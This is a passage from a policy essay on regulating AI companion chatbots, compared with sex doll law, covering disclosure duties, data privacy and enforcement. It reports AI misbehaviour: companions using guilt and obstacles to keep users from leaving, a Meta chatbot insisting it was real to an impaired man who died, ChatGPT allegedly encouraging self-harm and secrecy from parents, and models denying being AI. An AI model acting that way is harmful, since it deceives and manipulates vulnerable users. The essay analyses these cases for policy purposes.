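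California's approach also carries a constitutional risk. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that part of a different California law probably violated the First Amendment. That part required companies to assess whether their services might expose children to harmful material, which the court said forced them to give opinions on what content is harmful and to limit that content. An assessment of reminders, rewards and obstacles to leaving would be easier to defend than an assessment of a persona's opinions.

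### Vague words and difficult cases

Critics usually object that companies can't tell what the new lists forbid. Gluck asks where, under New York's law, "ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". If a fourteen-year-old shows a chatbot a poem and the chatbot says the last verse is lovely, the reply might count as both a personal opinion and flattery.

FPF's *The Rest of the West*, an analysis from Gluck's organisation, makes similar complaints about Washington's law. It notes that the law doesn't define "excessive praise", and that whether dialogue is "suggestive" depends on context. It also warns that the rules on isolation and keeping secrets may be hard to apply in families with conflict or abuse. For example, a gay teenager might ask whether he has to come out to a violent father. A chatbot that advised him to wait until he was safe would be encouraging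 him to withhold information from a parent. A cautious company might protect itself by programming the chatbot to avoid the subject altogether, but that would do less to protect the boy.

Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's bill in the state Assembly, acknowledged considerable opposition from technology and business groups. He replied that legislators had to act to prevent more deaths like Adam Raine's, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. Preventing such deaths is a strong reason to regulate suicide advice and encouragement to keep secrets, but a weaker one for banning personal opinions.

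A general duty would be even vaguer than these lists, so their vagueness is not a reason to prefer it. The best solution is probably a short list of clear prohibitions and a general duty that a regulator explains through guidance and examples. The list should include obstructing a goodbye and asking for money to keep a relationship alive, because both are fairly easy to recognise. Praise does not belong on it, because whether praise is encouraging or manipulative depends on how often it comes, what prompted it and who receives it.

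### Adults who want an affectionate companion

Most of the American rules avoid the charge of paternalism by protecting only minors. *A view from DC as chatbots go mainstream new laws proliferate*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes chatbot bills as seeking to "regulate loneliness" and decide what a healthy artificial relationship looks like. Many people accept that role for the state when the user is a minor, but an adult who pays for a companion that says it missed him can reasonably object that his relationships are his own business.

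However, some design rules protect adults' choices. A rule against obstructing users who say goodbye helps them leave when they have already decided to. The goodbye experiments support such a rule because so many people kept repeating that they wanted to go. A ban on romance or affection, by contrast, would prevent adults from having something they deliberately chose.

A similar rule can cover payments. An operator should be able to charge for a romantic companion, but not to have the persona beg the user to subscribe to save the relationship. This would remove the pressure while still letting the user buy the service at its stated price.

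Some adults may enjoy a companion that begs them to stay, perhaps as part of a role-play. A law could let them turn this behaviour on in the settings, provided it was off by default and easy to turn off again. If it were on by default, as with the emotion switch in the Chinese draft, the decision to turn it off would fall to people who are already attached. Opting in is still an imperfect safeguard, because a user may choose the clingy version when he is lonely and then find it hard to give up.

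### What the EU's ban on manipulation adds

The EU AI Act's ban on manipulative techniques, which has applied since February 2025, covers adults as well as minors and isn't limited to a list of features. It could therefore apply to a curiosity tactic or to a technique not yet invented. A company can violate the ban without intending harm.

The Act's threshold is much higher than those of the American laws, though. As with sex robots, the Act prohibits a technique only if it distorts behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Keeping a user for an extra eighty seconds after one goodbye would fall far short of that. According to the Act's preamble, harm can accumulate over time, so a regulator might have a case if a companion kept a user from sleep, work and friends for months. The regulator would need evidence that the companion's techniques caused this, and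 no trial has lasted long enough to provide it.

The separate ban on exploiting vulnerabilities also covers those due to a person's social or economic situation. The Act doesn't name loneliness, though a regulator could argue that extreme isolation is a social situation. For now, the Act protects adults from the worst manipulation, which most of the American companion laws don't do. But it does little about the everyday tactics that those laws restrict for children.

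## What must a company tell its users?

A company that offers an AI companion may have to tell its users that the companion isn't human and what the company records about their intimate lives. Sex doll law offers no model for the first duty, because nobody who buys a silicone doll mistakes it for a person. The second duty has a close precedent in connected sex toys, which are vibrators and similar devices that the owner or a partner controls through a phone app.

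### Who gets a notice, and how often

New York has the simplest rule. The New York State Senate's *§ 1702. Notifications* (2025) requires an operator to tell every user, in speech or in writing, that they are not communicating with a human. The operator must give this notice at the start of an interaction, but need not do so more than once a day. If the conversation continues, the operator must repeat the notice at least every three hours.

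The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires an operator to notify all users it knows to be minors, but adults only if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the companion was human. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law* (2025) points out that the statute doesn't explain how to apply this test. Someone who has downloaded Replika and chosen its face and name would be hard to mislead, so many adults may never get a notice.

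| Rule | Who must be told | When | Reminders |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Everyone | At the start, at most once a day | Every three hours |
| California, SB 243 | Known minors; adults only if a reasonable person would be misled | No set time | Every three hours, for known minors |
| Washington | Everyone | At the start | Every three hours; every hour for known minors and on companions aimed at minors |
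| Oregon | Users the operator knows or has reason to believe are minors; adults only if a reasonable person would think the companion human | No set time | Every three hours, for those minors |
| EU AI Act | Everyone, unless it is obvious | By the first interaction | No fixed interval |

Other states have mostly copied one of these patterns. According to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026), Colorado, Georgia, Iowa and Rhode Island require reminders for all users every three hours, as New York does. Idaho and Nebraska require reminders only for minors, and Connecticut uses the same intervals as Washington.

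Some legislators wanted to require much more. Oregon's first draft, on the Oregon Legislative Assembly's website, would have required a notice before every response. An earlier New York State Senate bill prescribed the notice's wording, including the sentence "It is unable to feel human emotion", and required type of at least sixteen points. The enacted law requires only a statement that the user isn't talking to a human. That statement is easier to defend in court, because American judges are more lenient about laws that make businesses state plain facts, and whether a machine could feel anything is more contested than whether it is human.

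A reminder every three hours will miss most conversations. Someone who talks to a companion for forty minutes every night could do so for years without seeing one. The rules also don't specify how long a pause must be to end an interaction, so it's unclear when a teenager who sends a few messages every half hour all day should see a reminder.

### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Article 50(1) requires the provider of an AI system that interacts with people to design it so that those people know they are dealing with AI. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026. Reed Smith confirms that the amendment postponing the Act's duties for high-risk systems did not change this date. The deadline did change for a separate duty to mark AI-generated output in a form that software can detect. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* explains that providers with systems already on the market had until 2 December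 2026 to comply.

The Act makes an exception where it is obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person that the interaction is artificial. Before the rule took effect, Frei and Sparzynski (2025) worried in *Why Simple Bot Transparency Won’t Protect Users From AI Companions* that this exception could exclude the people most at risk, since someone who builds a custom partner in an app knows it is software.

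The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) largely answer that worry, although they are not binding. They limit the exception to cases that leave "almost no doubt", and rule it out for systems open to the general public if children or other vulnerable people might find it less obvious that they are interacting with an AI. A robotic pet that closely resembles a real animal doesn't qualify. So the maker of a lifelike sex robot would be unwise to rely on the exception, even though buyers know what they have bought.

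The European Commission says in its guidelines that one prominent notice is usually enough, but that periodic reminders are "likely to be necessary" for AI companions because users may become attached. It doesn't set an interval, and it warns that people stop noticing a banner they see too often. Neither a line in the terms and conditions nor calling the chatbot an "assistant" counts as a notice.

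### Do notices change anything?

In Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*, New York legislator Alex Bores said that users know they are talking to AI but start treating it as human, and that a reminder "interrupts that process" of becoming attached. But two large experiments from 2026 give little support to the idea that a label changes how people respond to a chatbot.

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) analysed responses from 2,610 people who had been in a dispute with someone they knew. Each discussed the dispute with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had instructed to take the user's side. Some participants saw a banner above the whole conversation that read "This chatbot is AI, not human". The banner had no detectable effect on how much they trusted the chatbot, whether they would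 return to it, or how sure they were that they had been in the right.

A stronger banner warned that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong. Compared with people who saw no banner, those who saw this one trusted the chatbot slightly less and were slightly less inclined to use it again. But they felt just as well understood, and they were no more willing to make up with the other person.

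*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested an Article 50-style label on 1,500 British adults. A chatbot argued for a government policy, and the researchers measured how far each person's opinion moved on a 100-point scale.

| What participants saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 points |
| A prominent AI label | 13.1 points |
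| The label, plus the chatbot's instructions and its hidden aim | 6.3 points |

The label probably failed because people already knew they were talking to AI. In every group, including the one without a label, 98% or 99% knew. But learning what the chatbot was trying to do halved its influence.

An AI companion's operator could similarly be required to disclose any instruction to keep users talking. I think this would be more useful than another reminder that the companion is a machine, but it may not work as well as it did for politics. People in the other experiment were also told what the chatbot would do, in a warning about flattery, and it still influenced them. Perhaps people find it easier to resist a policy argument than a sympathetic listener. An operator that had trained its model to keep people talking might also have no written instruction to disclose.

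Labels can matter when people would otherwise be unsure who wrote something. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) cites several studies in which people found supportive messages less empathetic when they were labelled as AI-written. But the effect isn't reliable. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), readers preferred AI-written relationship advice to advice from humans regardless of the label. About 31% failed a recall check, so many may not have registered the label.

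These experiments cast doubt on Bores's theory but don't refute it, because none measured attachment or involved a companion that people had known for months. The break reminders in California and Oregon might reduce the time minors spend talking, even if the accompanying statement about AI does nothing. Both states require the two messages together, so it will be hard to tell which one had an effect.

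### Reminders that could hurt lonely or anxious users

Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study health and technology, argued in a February 2026 opinion paper that reminding users a chatbot isn't human may be harmful. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises their reasoning. People in relationships with chatbots already know this and become attached anyway. Many confide in a chatbot because a machine won't judge them or gossip about them, and confiding tends to deepen attachment. A reminder could therefore strengthen the attachment it is meant to weaken.

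Reminding users that a companion is not a person could also cause pain. Someone who feels supported only by a companion may feel lonelier after the reminder. The two researchers fear that, in extreme cases, a reminder that the companion exists in a different reality could worsen suicidal thoughts in a user who longs to join it there.

Some research supports parts of this argument. One participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) felt sad about venting to an AI "because it feels like I have no one else". But that sadness came from knowing the truth, and the study doesn't show that a notice would have made it worse. *Coping with Emotional Distress via Self-Disclosure to Robots* cites a study in which socially anxious people were less tense with a robot than with a person, so a notice might encourage them to reveal more. No experiment has yet compared lonely or anxious users who receive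 the legally required reminders with similar users who don't.

The timing of reminders is also in dispute. Frei and Sparzynski suggest that legislators could limit them to emotional or intimate conversations, where users are most likely to forget they are talking to an AI, but Laestadius and Campos-Castillo expect reminders to do the most harm in those conversations. An operator could settle much of this by randomly varying the timing for consenting adults and offering help to anyone who became distressed. No one has yet done this, so Washington's requirement of hourly reminders for minors is based on a guess about what helps.

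### Notices still prevent deception

A notice can be justified even if it never reduces attachment, because some people are deceived. In an experiment described by PsyPost, 322 people thought they were getting to know another participant by text, but half were talking to a character generated by a Google model. When the conversation was about emotional subjects, people felt closer to the AI than others did to a real human. In a second experiment, people felt less close to the AI when the researchers told them what it was. A company that hid the fact that its companion was AI could therefore lead some users to feel closer to it than they would have if they had known.

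Deception can also be dangerous. Reuters reported in August 2025 on Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man from New Jersey whose mental abilities had declined after a stroke. A flirtatious Meta chatbot called "Big sis Billie" repeatedly told him she was real and gave him an address in New York. He fell on his way to meet her and later died of his injuries. Meta had put a notice about AI at the top of the chat, but the chatbot's messages contradicted it. Washington's ban on chatbots claiming to be human therefore matters more than how often it requires notices.

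Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) propose in *Disclosure By Design* that a model should always admit to being AI when a user sincerely asks. They distinguish questions about identity from questions about a role. A companion could answer "yes" to "Are you my girlfriend?", because that is a role it can play, but would have to tell the truth if asked whether it was human. This rule would suit AI companions well because it protects people who are unsure without interrupting everyone else. The European Commission expects the same of providers under Article 50.

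Current models don't reliably disclose that they are AI. In 7,000 text tests and 42,000 voice tests, Gausen and colleagues found that models usually did so under ordinary instructions, much less often when told to play a human character, and hardly ever when told to deny being AI. AI companions are almost always playing a character, so an operator can't assume that the underlying model will tell users it is AI.

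A clear notice at the start that the companion is an AI, and a truthful answer when users ask, are little trouble for users and protect the few who think they are talking to a person. The case for repeating the notice to adults who already know is much weaker.

### What We-Vibe recorded

The European Commission treats telling users that a companion is a machine as a separate duty from telling them what its operator does with their words, so an operator must do both. Being told that a companion is a machine could even encourage people to confide in it, which would make the second duty more important.

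The We-Vibe 4 Plus was a vibrator that couples could control remotely through an app called We-Connect. In August 2016, two hackers from New Zealand showed at Def Con, a security conference, that the app was sending the device's temperature and vibration settings to its Canadian manufacturer, Standard Innovation. The company said it used such data to diagnose faults and improve its products.

An Illinois customer, known in court as N.P., sued in September. She alleged that the company had recorded the date and time of each use and the vibration intensity and pattern, and had linked these to customers' email addresses. Her claims were:

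- illegal interception of communications, under the federal Wiretap Act and an Illinois eavesdropping law, because a partner's commands passed through the app;
- consumer fraud, because the company had not disclosed what it collected;
- intrusion upon seclusion, a privacy claim for prying into someone's private affairs;
- unjust enrichment, because customers had paid for a product they would not have bought on those terms.

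The company settled in March 2017 for about US$3.75 million, without admitting wrongdoing. App users could claim up to $10,000 each from a fund of $3 million, and other buyers could claim up to $199 each from the rest. About 100,000 people had used the app, so each would have received about $30 if everyone had claimed. Standard Innovation also agreed to stop collecting personal details through registration, delete those it had, and explain its practices more clearly in its privacy notice.

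The customers complained that the company itself knew when and how they used a vibrator, so their claim didn't depend on hackers having stolen anything. But because the case settled, no judge decided whether secretly collecting such data was illegal.

### Lovense's security failures

A rival company, Lovense, shows how little a privacy notice protects users if the product isn't secure. In November 2017 a user found that its Android app had saved a six-minute audio recording made while he was using his device. Lovense called the recording a minor bug and said the file had never left the phone. Even if that is true, he had let the app use his phone's microphone only to send voice clips, and hadn't agreed to be recorded during sex.

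Customers also sued Lovense's maker, Hytto, in California, and in 2019 a federal judge allowed a wiretapping claim to continue. He treated the vibration settings that one partner sent to another as the contents of a communication, but not the date and time of use. On that reasoning, the words people exchange with an AI companion are even more clearly contents. But the companion's operator would have a better defence than Hytto, because users send their messages to its service and not to another person.

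In July 2025, a security researcher known as BobDaHacker revealed two more flaws, both serious. Anyone who knew a Lovense username could find the email address behind it, and anyone with the email address could take over the account without a password. The flaws were particularly dangerous for webcam performers, who publish their usernames but often hide their real names.

The researcher had reported the flaws in March. Lovense said a full repair of the email flaw would take fourteen months, because a faster one would force people with older versions of the app to upgrade at once. After the story became public, Lovense repaired the flaw within days. A deadline for repairing serious flaws would have helped much more here than a duty to inform users, since a customer could have read an honest notice and still been exposed.

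### Why a chat log reveals more than a device record

A connected vibrator might record that its owner used it at 22:40 on a Tuesday for twelve minutes at high intensity. Such a record is embarrassing, and a year of them could show when the owner's partner was away, but not what the owner was thinking about.

A companion's log of the same twelve minutes might contain a sexual fantasy, the name of a colleague who featured in it, and a remark that the user hasn't told his wife he is attracted to men. It could also include details of an illness, a debt or a crime. The colleague and the wife never agreed to be in the log, and they can't ask for it to be deleted if they don't know it exists.

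Chat logs are also harder to make anonymous than device data. Standard Innovation could have removed the email addresses from its data and still learned how often its motors overheated. Even if an operator removes the email address from a year of intimate conversations, the text may still contain the user's town, job and children's names.

One part of the We-Vibe settlement can't apply to AI companions because a companion, unlike a vibrator, needs some memory of its user. An operator can still keep that memory separate from other uses. Remembering that a user's mother is ill is part of the service he asked for, but letting staff read the conversation, training a new model on it and using it to choose advertisements are separate uses. He should be able to refuse each of them without losing his companion.

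People may also reveal more to a companion than they would on a form. In *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026), participants recognised that a chatbot doesn't care about them as a person might, but its apparent understanding and helpfulness still affected what they disclosed, how much they trusted it and what privacy they expected.

### Italy's fine on Replika's maker

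The best-known penalty for failing to explain how a companion uses data came from Italy, where the privacy regulator, the Garante, announced in May 2025 that it had fined Replika's developer, Luka, €5 million. The decision concerned Replika as it was in February 2023, when the Garante issued its earlier order.

European data protection law requires a company to have a legal basis, such as consent or the need to perform a contract, for each way it uses personal data. The Garante found that Luka had not properly identified its legal bases. Luka's privacy policy had several other faults. For example, it was available only in English, though Italians could use the app. The fine also covered the weak age checks mentioned earlier. The regulator opened a separate investigation into how Luka had trained the model behind Replika. As of early December 2026, no court is known to have overturned the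 fine.

If a policy lists many kinds of data and many purposes without linking each kind of data to its purposes, readers cannot tell what will happen to a particular message. This fault justifies the fine better than the policy's length or dullness does, because a short policy could have it too.

### Leaks from companion apps

Several companion services have since exposed the kind of material that makes such information important.

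- In September 2024, a hacker took data from Muah.AI, a site for sexual companions. It included about 1.9 million email addresses along with the instructions users had written for their personas. Some of these described the sexual abuse of children, and many email addresses contained the user's real name.
- In October 2025, the news site Cybernews reported that the maker of Chattee Chat and GiMe Chat had left a server open. It exposed about 43 million messages and more than 600,000 images and videos from some 400,000 users.
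- In November 2025, 404 Media reported that Secret Desires, an erotic chatbot service, had left nearly two million images and videos publicly accessible. Some were photographs of real women that users had uploaded to make sexual images.
- In January 2026, researchers found that anyone with a Google account could read about 50,000 conversations between children and a talking toy made by Bondu.

The Chattee data contained no names, but someone could match its internet addresses and device identifiers with other leaked records. The women in the Secret Desires photographs were worse off than the users, because they were not the company's customers and no notice from it could have reached them.

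These leaks also complicate the case for monitoring childlike personas. The Muah.AI data revealed conduct that police might want to know about, but a criminal could use the same records for blackmail. An operator that keeps its logs longer for safety purposes exposes more data to theft.

### Why small print is not enough

Companies usually answer complaints about data by saying that the user accepted their terms. Regulators had begun to reject this answer before AI companions were common. In February 2017, a month before the We-Vibe settlement, the American television maker Vizio paid $2.2 million to settle claims that it had secretly recorded what people watched. Vizio also had to show viewers a prominent notice, separate from the privacy policy, and get their express consent.

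European law similarly requires a company to make a request for consent clearly distinguishable from other matters, and consent to use data about someone's sex life must be explicit. Clicking "I agree" under twenty pages of terms is poor evidence that a person agreed to let strangers read his sexual conversations, because he probably didn't know he was being asked.

None of the four American companion laws compared here requires an operator to tell users what it records. Oregon's comes closest, requiring an operator to try to prevent the companion from misrepresenting its "training data" to users it knows or has reason to believe are minors. If the company trains its model on users' messages, this would seem to cover a companion that told a teenager it never learned from what she said. A duty to tell users what is recorded has to come from general privacy law, such as California's, which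 makes larger businesses give notice when they collect personal information.

That rule should be broader. A companion that says "your secrets are safe with me" can undo an honest privacy notice as easily as "Big sis Billie" undid Meta's label, and the user is more likely to remember what the companion said. Legislators could forbid companions to promise confidentiality that the operator doesn't provide. They could also require operators to ask permission when a conversation first becomes intimate before using it for staff review, training or advertising, with a sentence or two on each use. Some users would click through without reading, but they would have had a fair chance to refuse.

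## Who can enforce rules on dolls and on chatbots?

A company may break its promise to keep intimate conversations private, just as a buyer may ignore a ban on childlike dolls. Enforcement depends on who finds out and what they can do about it. A doll changes hands several times between the factory and the buyer's home, and the authorities have a chance to stop it at each stage. An AI companion also depends on several companies, but most of them keep serving the user after the download, so regulators have longer to act.

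### From the factory to the bedroom

The manufacturer and seller of a doll are often in China or Japan, where prosecutors in the buyer's country can't easily reach them. Britain's offence of posting an obscene article is little help with imports, because it applies only to the sender. That leaves enforcement to the online marketplace that displayed the doll, customs officers who could open the parcel, and police who might search the buyer's home.

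Customs officers can examine only a small share of what arrives. The European Commission counted about 4.6 billion low-value parcels entering the EU in 2024, roughly 12 million a day. A full-size doll's size and weight make it easier to notice than most goods, but the seller can label it a mannequin.

Customs powers may also depend on what is legal inside the country. In 1982 British officers seized inflatable adult dolls that a company called Conegate had imported from Germany. The European Court of Justice ruled in 1986 that Britain could not cite public morality to keep out goods that people could lawfully make and sell there. The Crown Prosecution Service tells prosecutors that a concession made in the case, that adult dolls are not obscene, does not cover childlike dolls.

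The best-known British figures on seizures date from July 2017, when the National Crime Agency said that border officers had seized 123 childlike dolls since March 2016. Prosecutors had charged seven people with importing one, and six of those cases also involved allegations about child abuse images. That is one person charged for about every eighteen dolls, although some investigations may still have been open.

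The six-out-of-seven figure may overstate how dangerous people who buy these dolls are, because charging decisions can affect such figures. The Crown Prosecution Service now treats other evidence of a sexual interest in children as a reason to prosecute, and the lack of it as a reason not to. A man who ordered a doll and did nothing else illegal is therefore less likely to appear in the statistics. The agency's 75% figure for abuse images, which Germany's judges cited, is less affected because it counts searches instead of charges, though police still choose whom to search.

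### The case against Shein

In France, officials targeted the marketplaces. On 1 November 2025 the consumer-protection agency reported the online retailer Shein to prosecutors for listing sex dolls that, judging by their descriptions, clearly represented children. Prosecutors opened investigations into Shein and three other marketplaces, AliExpress, Temu and Wish. Within days Shein stopped selling all sex dolls, and a spokesman said the company would give the authorities buyers' names if they asked.

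Shein could remove the dolls much faster than customs officers could have found them in the post. But it also removed adult dolls, which were legal.

The French government then asked a Paris court to suspend Shein's site for three months. On 19 December the court refused, finding a suspension disproportionate because the illegal listings were sporadic and Shein had taken them down. It did order Shein to check buyers' ages before selling sexual products that could count as pornographic. The government appealed, but Shein still had plenty of European customers the following August, according to AFP's *Shein grapples with EU backlash, but clients keep coming* (2026).

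In February 2026 the European Commission opened its own proceedings against Shein under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It named childlike dolls among the illegal products that concerned it. The Commission is not known to have reached a decision by early December.

The Act requires marketplaces to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective measures" against the risk of illegal listings, as the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act* explains. It doesn't make them liable for every illegal item that an outside seller lists. The Commission therefore has to show that Shein's precautions were inadequate, which takes much longer than finding a doll on its site.

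Two other cases suggest what Shein may face. In July the Commission fined AliExpress €550 million, its largest penalty under the Act so far, for failing to stop the sale of counterfeit, unsafe and illegal products (Stan, *AliExpress fine*, 2026). Temu received a €200 million fine, and the EU has since approved Temu's plan for improvement (Euronews, *Temu falls into line as EU backs its action plan*, 2026). Fines this large give a marketplace a good reason to look for illegal dolls itself, but they don't affect a seller that uses its own website.

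### From the model to the user

An AI companion often starts with a model that another company developed. The operator adds a persona, rents computers to run it, offers it through an app store or a website, and takes payment by card. The model developer, the computing provider, the app store and the card company can each stop serving the operator, sometimes faster than a court could act.

A model's developer can enforce rules on chatbots built on it only while it controls access to the model. In 2021 OpenAI told the programmer Jason Rohrer to filter and monitor conversations with Samantha, a chatbot he had built on GPT-3. He refused and lost access to the model. If OpenAI had published GPT-3 for anyone to download, he could have kept Samantha running.

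App stores can also enforce rules. Apple bans overtly sexual material from its store, and Google has a similar rule. But a reviewer who tries an app for an hour sees only a little of what its personas might say, and an operator can put an explicit version on its website. A hosting company can refuse to carry that website, though the operator can often move to a host in another country.

Payment companies probably have the most power over commercial sexual services. In July 2025 the game shop Steam removed many adult games, and its competitor Itch.io hid all its adult games from search, after payment companies objected. Collective Shout, which also opposes childlike dolls, had urged those companies to act over games depicting rape and incest. Many of the games Itch.io hid depicted neither. The First Amendment doesn't restrict private companies, so they can shut out erotic material that an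 American legislature could not ban. The people affected may have no way to appeal.

Someone who runs a downloaded model on his own computer needs none of these companies, and the new laws barely apply to him. The final text of California's SB 1119, reproduced by CalMatters (2026), defines an operator as a person who "makes a companion chatbot available to a user in the state". The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) similarly covers people who provide a companion to a user, and doesn't count operators among the users it protects. A man who builds a companion for himself hardly fits either definition. Someone who publishes a ready-made persona with the software to run it might count as an operator, but a company that publishes only a general-purpose model probably would not.

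Police usually find such users only when they come into contact with a service or another person, as Steven Anderegg allegedly did on Instagram.

### Lawsuits, penalties and court orders

State companion laws put most of the duties on the operator, but they differ in who can sue it and for how much.

| Law | Who can sue | What they can claim |
|---|---|---|
| New York, first law | Attorney general | Up to $15,000 a day |
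| New York, second law | Attorney general | Up to $25,000 per violation, plus damages, refunds and the operator's profits |
| California, SB 243 | Injured users | Their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
| California, SB 1119 | Public prosecutors | Up to $5,000 per affected child for negligence, $15,000 if intentional |
| California, SB 1119 | Harmed children or their parents | Actual damages |
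| Oregon | Individuals | $1,000 per violation |

Mondaq reports that New York's first law sets a daily penalty. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) reports that Oregon sets fixed damages and that Washington also lets individuals sue.

Fixed damages matter because the harm a companion does is often real but hard to value in money. A teenager in Oregon wouldn't have to show how much harm a companion did by making her feel guilty for saying goodbye. But under SB 1119 she would need to have suffered serious emotional distress or lost more than $1,000. A parent in Megan Garcia's position could probably meet that test, but a girl whose companion delayed her for a minute every night could not. Only a public prosecutor could act on her behalf. Prosecutors have limited time, but they can threaten large penalties. If one careless update affected 50,000 children, the maximum penalty for negligence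 would be $250 million.

New York's attorney general can also ask a court to order a company to destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer-protection law, obtained a similar order in 2021 against Everalbum, a photo app that had used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition. Such an order takes away what the company gained by breaking the law, which a fine might not do.

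Shutting down an AI companion, however, could also destroy the persona that users are attached to, and they might mourn it as some Soulmate users did. Courts should therefore reserve shutdowns for operators that can't or won't fix a dangerous product, and warn users first when that is safe.

### Who will audit companions in California

California's SB 1119 requires risk assessments starting in July 2027. An operator already in business has until 1 January 2029 to complete its first independent audit and must repeat it every two years. The operator must also get an audit before releasing a major change that its own assessment shows would increase the risk to children.

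A separate statute, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, according to CIO Dive. SB 1119 has two versions of its audit section. The version that applies if AB 1405 takes effect on time omits detailed rules on auditors' independence, so their independence will depend largely on the registry.

The attorney general receives a summary of each audit, but can get the full report only "for cause". The public sees a shorter summary. An attorney general who needs the full report to discover a problem might struggle to show cause for requesting it.

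The largest gap is that California exempts operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue from audits until 2032. OpenAI and Meta are well above that figure, but most companies that specialise in companions are probably below it. PolyBuzz and Talkie were the most manipulative apps in the goodbye tests, and if their operators qualify for the exemption, they won't need an audit until then. They will still have to assess their own risks if they admit children.

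Starting in July 2027, operators in California will also have to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services, according to Mondaq. The number will be hard to interpret, because it could be high either because many users are distressed or because the detector is too sensitive.

### Eight states against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. All but Arizona's are Republicans, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026) reports that they want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards.

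WDBO's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) describes the main allegations. Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt others or kill themselves. Arizona says it encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents or friends. OpenAI answered that it already has safeguards for teenagers and wants rules for the whole industry, "not just one company". It also said that teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, but this does little to answer the suits, which are mostly about people who used it far more intensively.

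The states are relying on general consumer-protection laws. Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska have passed companion laws, but the laws don't take effect until July 2027, and the other five states have none. English and Norwegian prosecutors did the same with dolls, using older laws before anyone had written new ones. Consumer-protection law fits the allegation that OpenAI misled people about safety, but it would be less useful against a company that openly sold a clingy companion.

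Other states had already sued chatbot companies. Kentucky's attorney general, who defended the state's doll ban, brought what was reportedly the first state case against a companion company, according to Nelson Mullins. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive in June (Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026)).

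The states' model is their litigation against Meta over social media. WDBO reports that in August Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement that included stronger protections for children. The terms didn't bind Meta's competitors, but Meta had good reason to want them under the same expensive restrictions and quickly urged them to adopt similar measures.

### Federal inquiries and the attempt to override state laws

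The FTC began its own inquiry in September 2025. It ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the developer of Character.AI, to explain how they test companions for harm, profit from users' engagement and protect minors. The commission used a power to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law, so the companies must provide information but don't have to change their products.

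President Donald Trump has tried to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also asked advisers to draft federal legislation overriding such laws.

The draft legislation was supposed to exempt state child-safety laws, so most companion rules would be at less risk from it than other AI laws would. Rules that also protect adults, such as Washington's ban on chatbots claiming to be human, would be at greater risk. The order's instructions to the task force contain no similar exemption.

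But an executive order can't repeal a state law. To override one, the federal government needs an act of Congress or a successful lawsuit, and Congress is not known to have passed a statute overriding the companion laws by early December. New York's governor signed the state's second law in October despite Trump's warnings. Levy reports that governors still accept that the federal government could do more than they can.

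### Are chatbot operators easier to supervise?

A large companion operator is much easier to supervise than someone importing dolls. It has a known address, continues to provide its service after the sale, and keeps records of what happened. Users and parents may also complain about it, whereas a man who has bought an illegal doll has good reason to keep quiet. An anonymous operator abroad that takes payment in cryptocurrency is more like a foreign doll seller.

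Chat logs can be powerful evidence because they show how a person used a chatbot more precisely than anyone could reconstruct the use of a doll. Florida's complaint cites logs connected to a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, according to State AG Report's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. The Office of Assemblymember Buffy Wicks (2026) says that ChatGPT mentioned suicide to Adam Raine 1,275 times, six times as often as he did.

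But OpenAI could already detect the danger while Raine was alive. His parents' lawsuit alleges that its systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm and that the company did not intervene. A log can help a court decide who was responsible, but it prevents harm only if someone acts on it in time.

Acting in time requires constant monitoring. Tobey and colleagues found that all twelve state laws require operators to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts. Suppose an operator screens a million conversations a day, of which 100 involve a real emergency. If its software catches 95 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it will also flag 9,999 harmless conversations. Fewer than one in a hundred flagged conversations would be an emergency, so staff who reviewed them all would spend most of their time reading harmless private conversations.

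An operator can reduce this intrusion by having software check each message and offer a crisis line without storing the result or showing it to anyone. SB 1119 limits this option for children. Once an operator has notified a parent about an imminent threat, or learned that conversations led a child to serious self-harm or death, it must keep the conversations that indicate serious self-harm for at least three years and can't delete the child's account during that time. This preserves evidence for grieving parents, but it also prevents a child who recovers from erasing the record.

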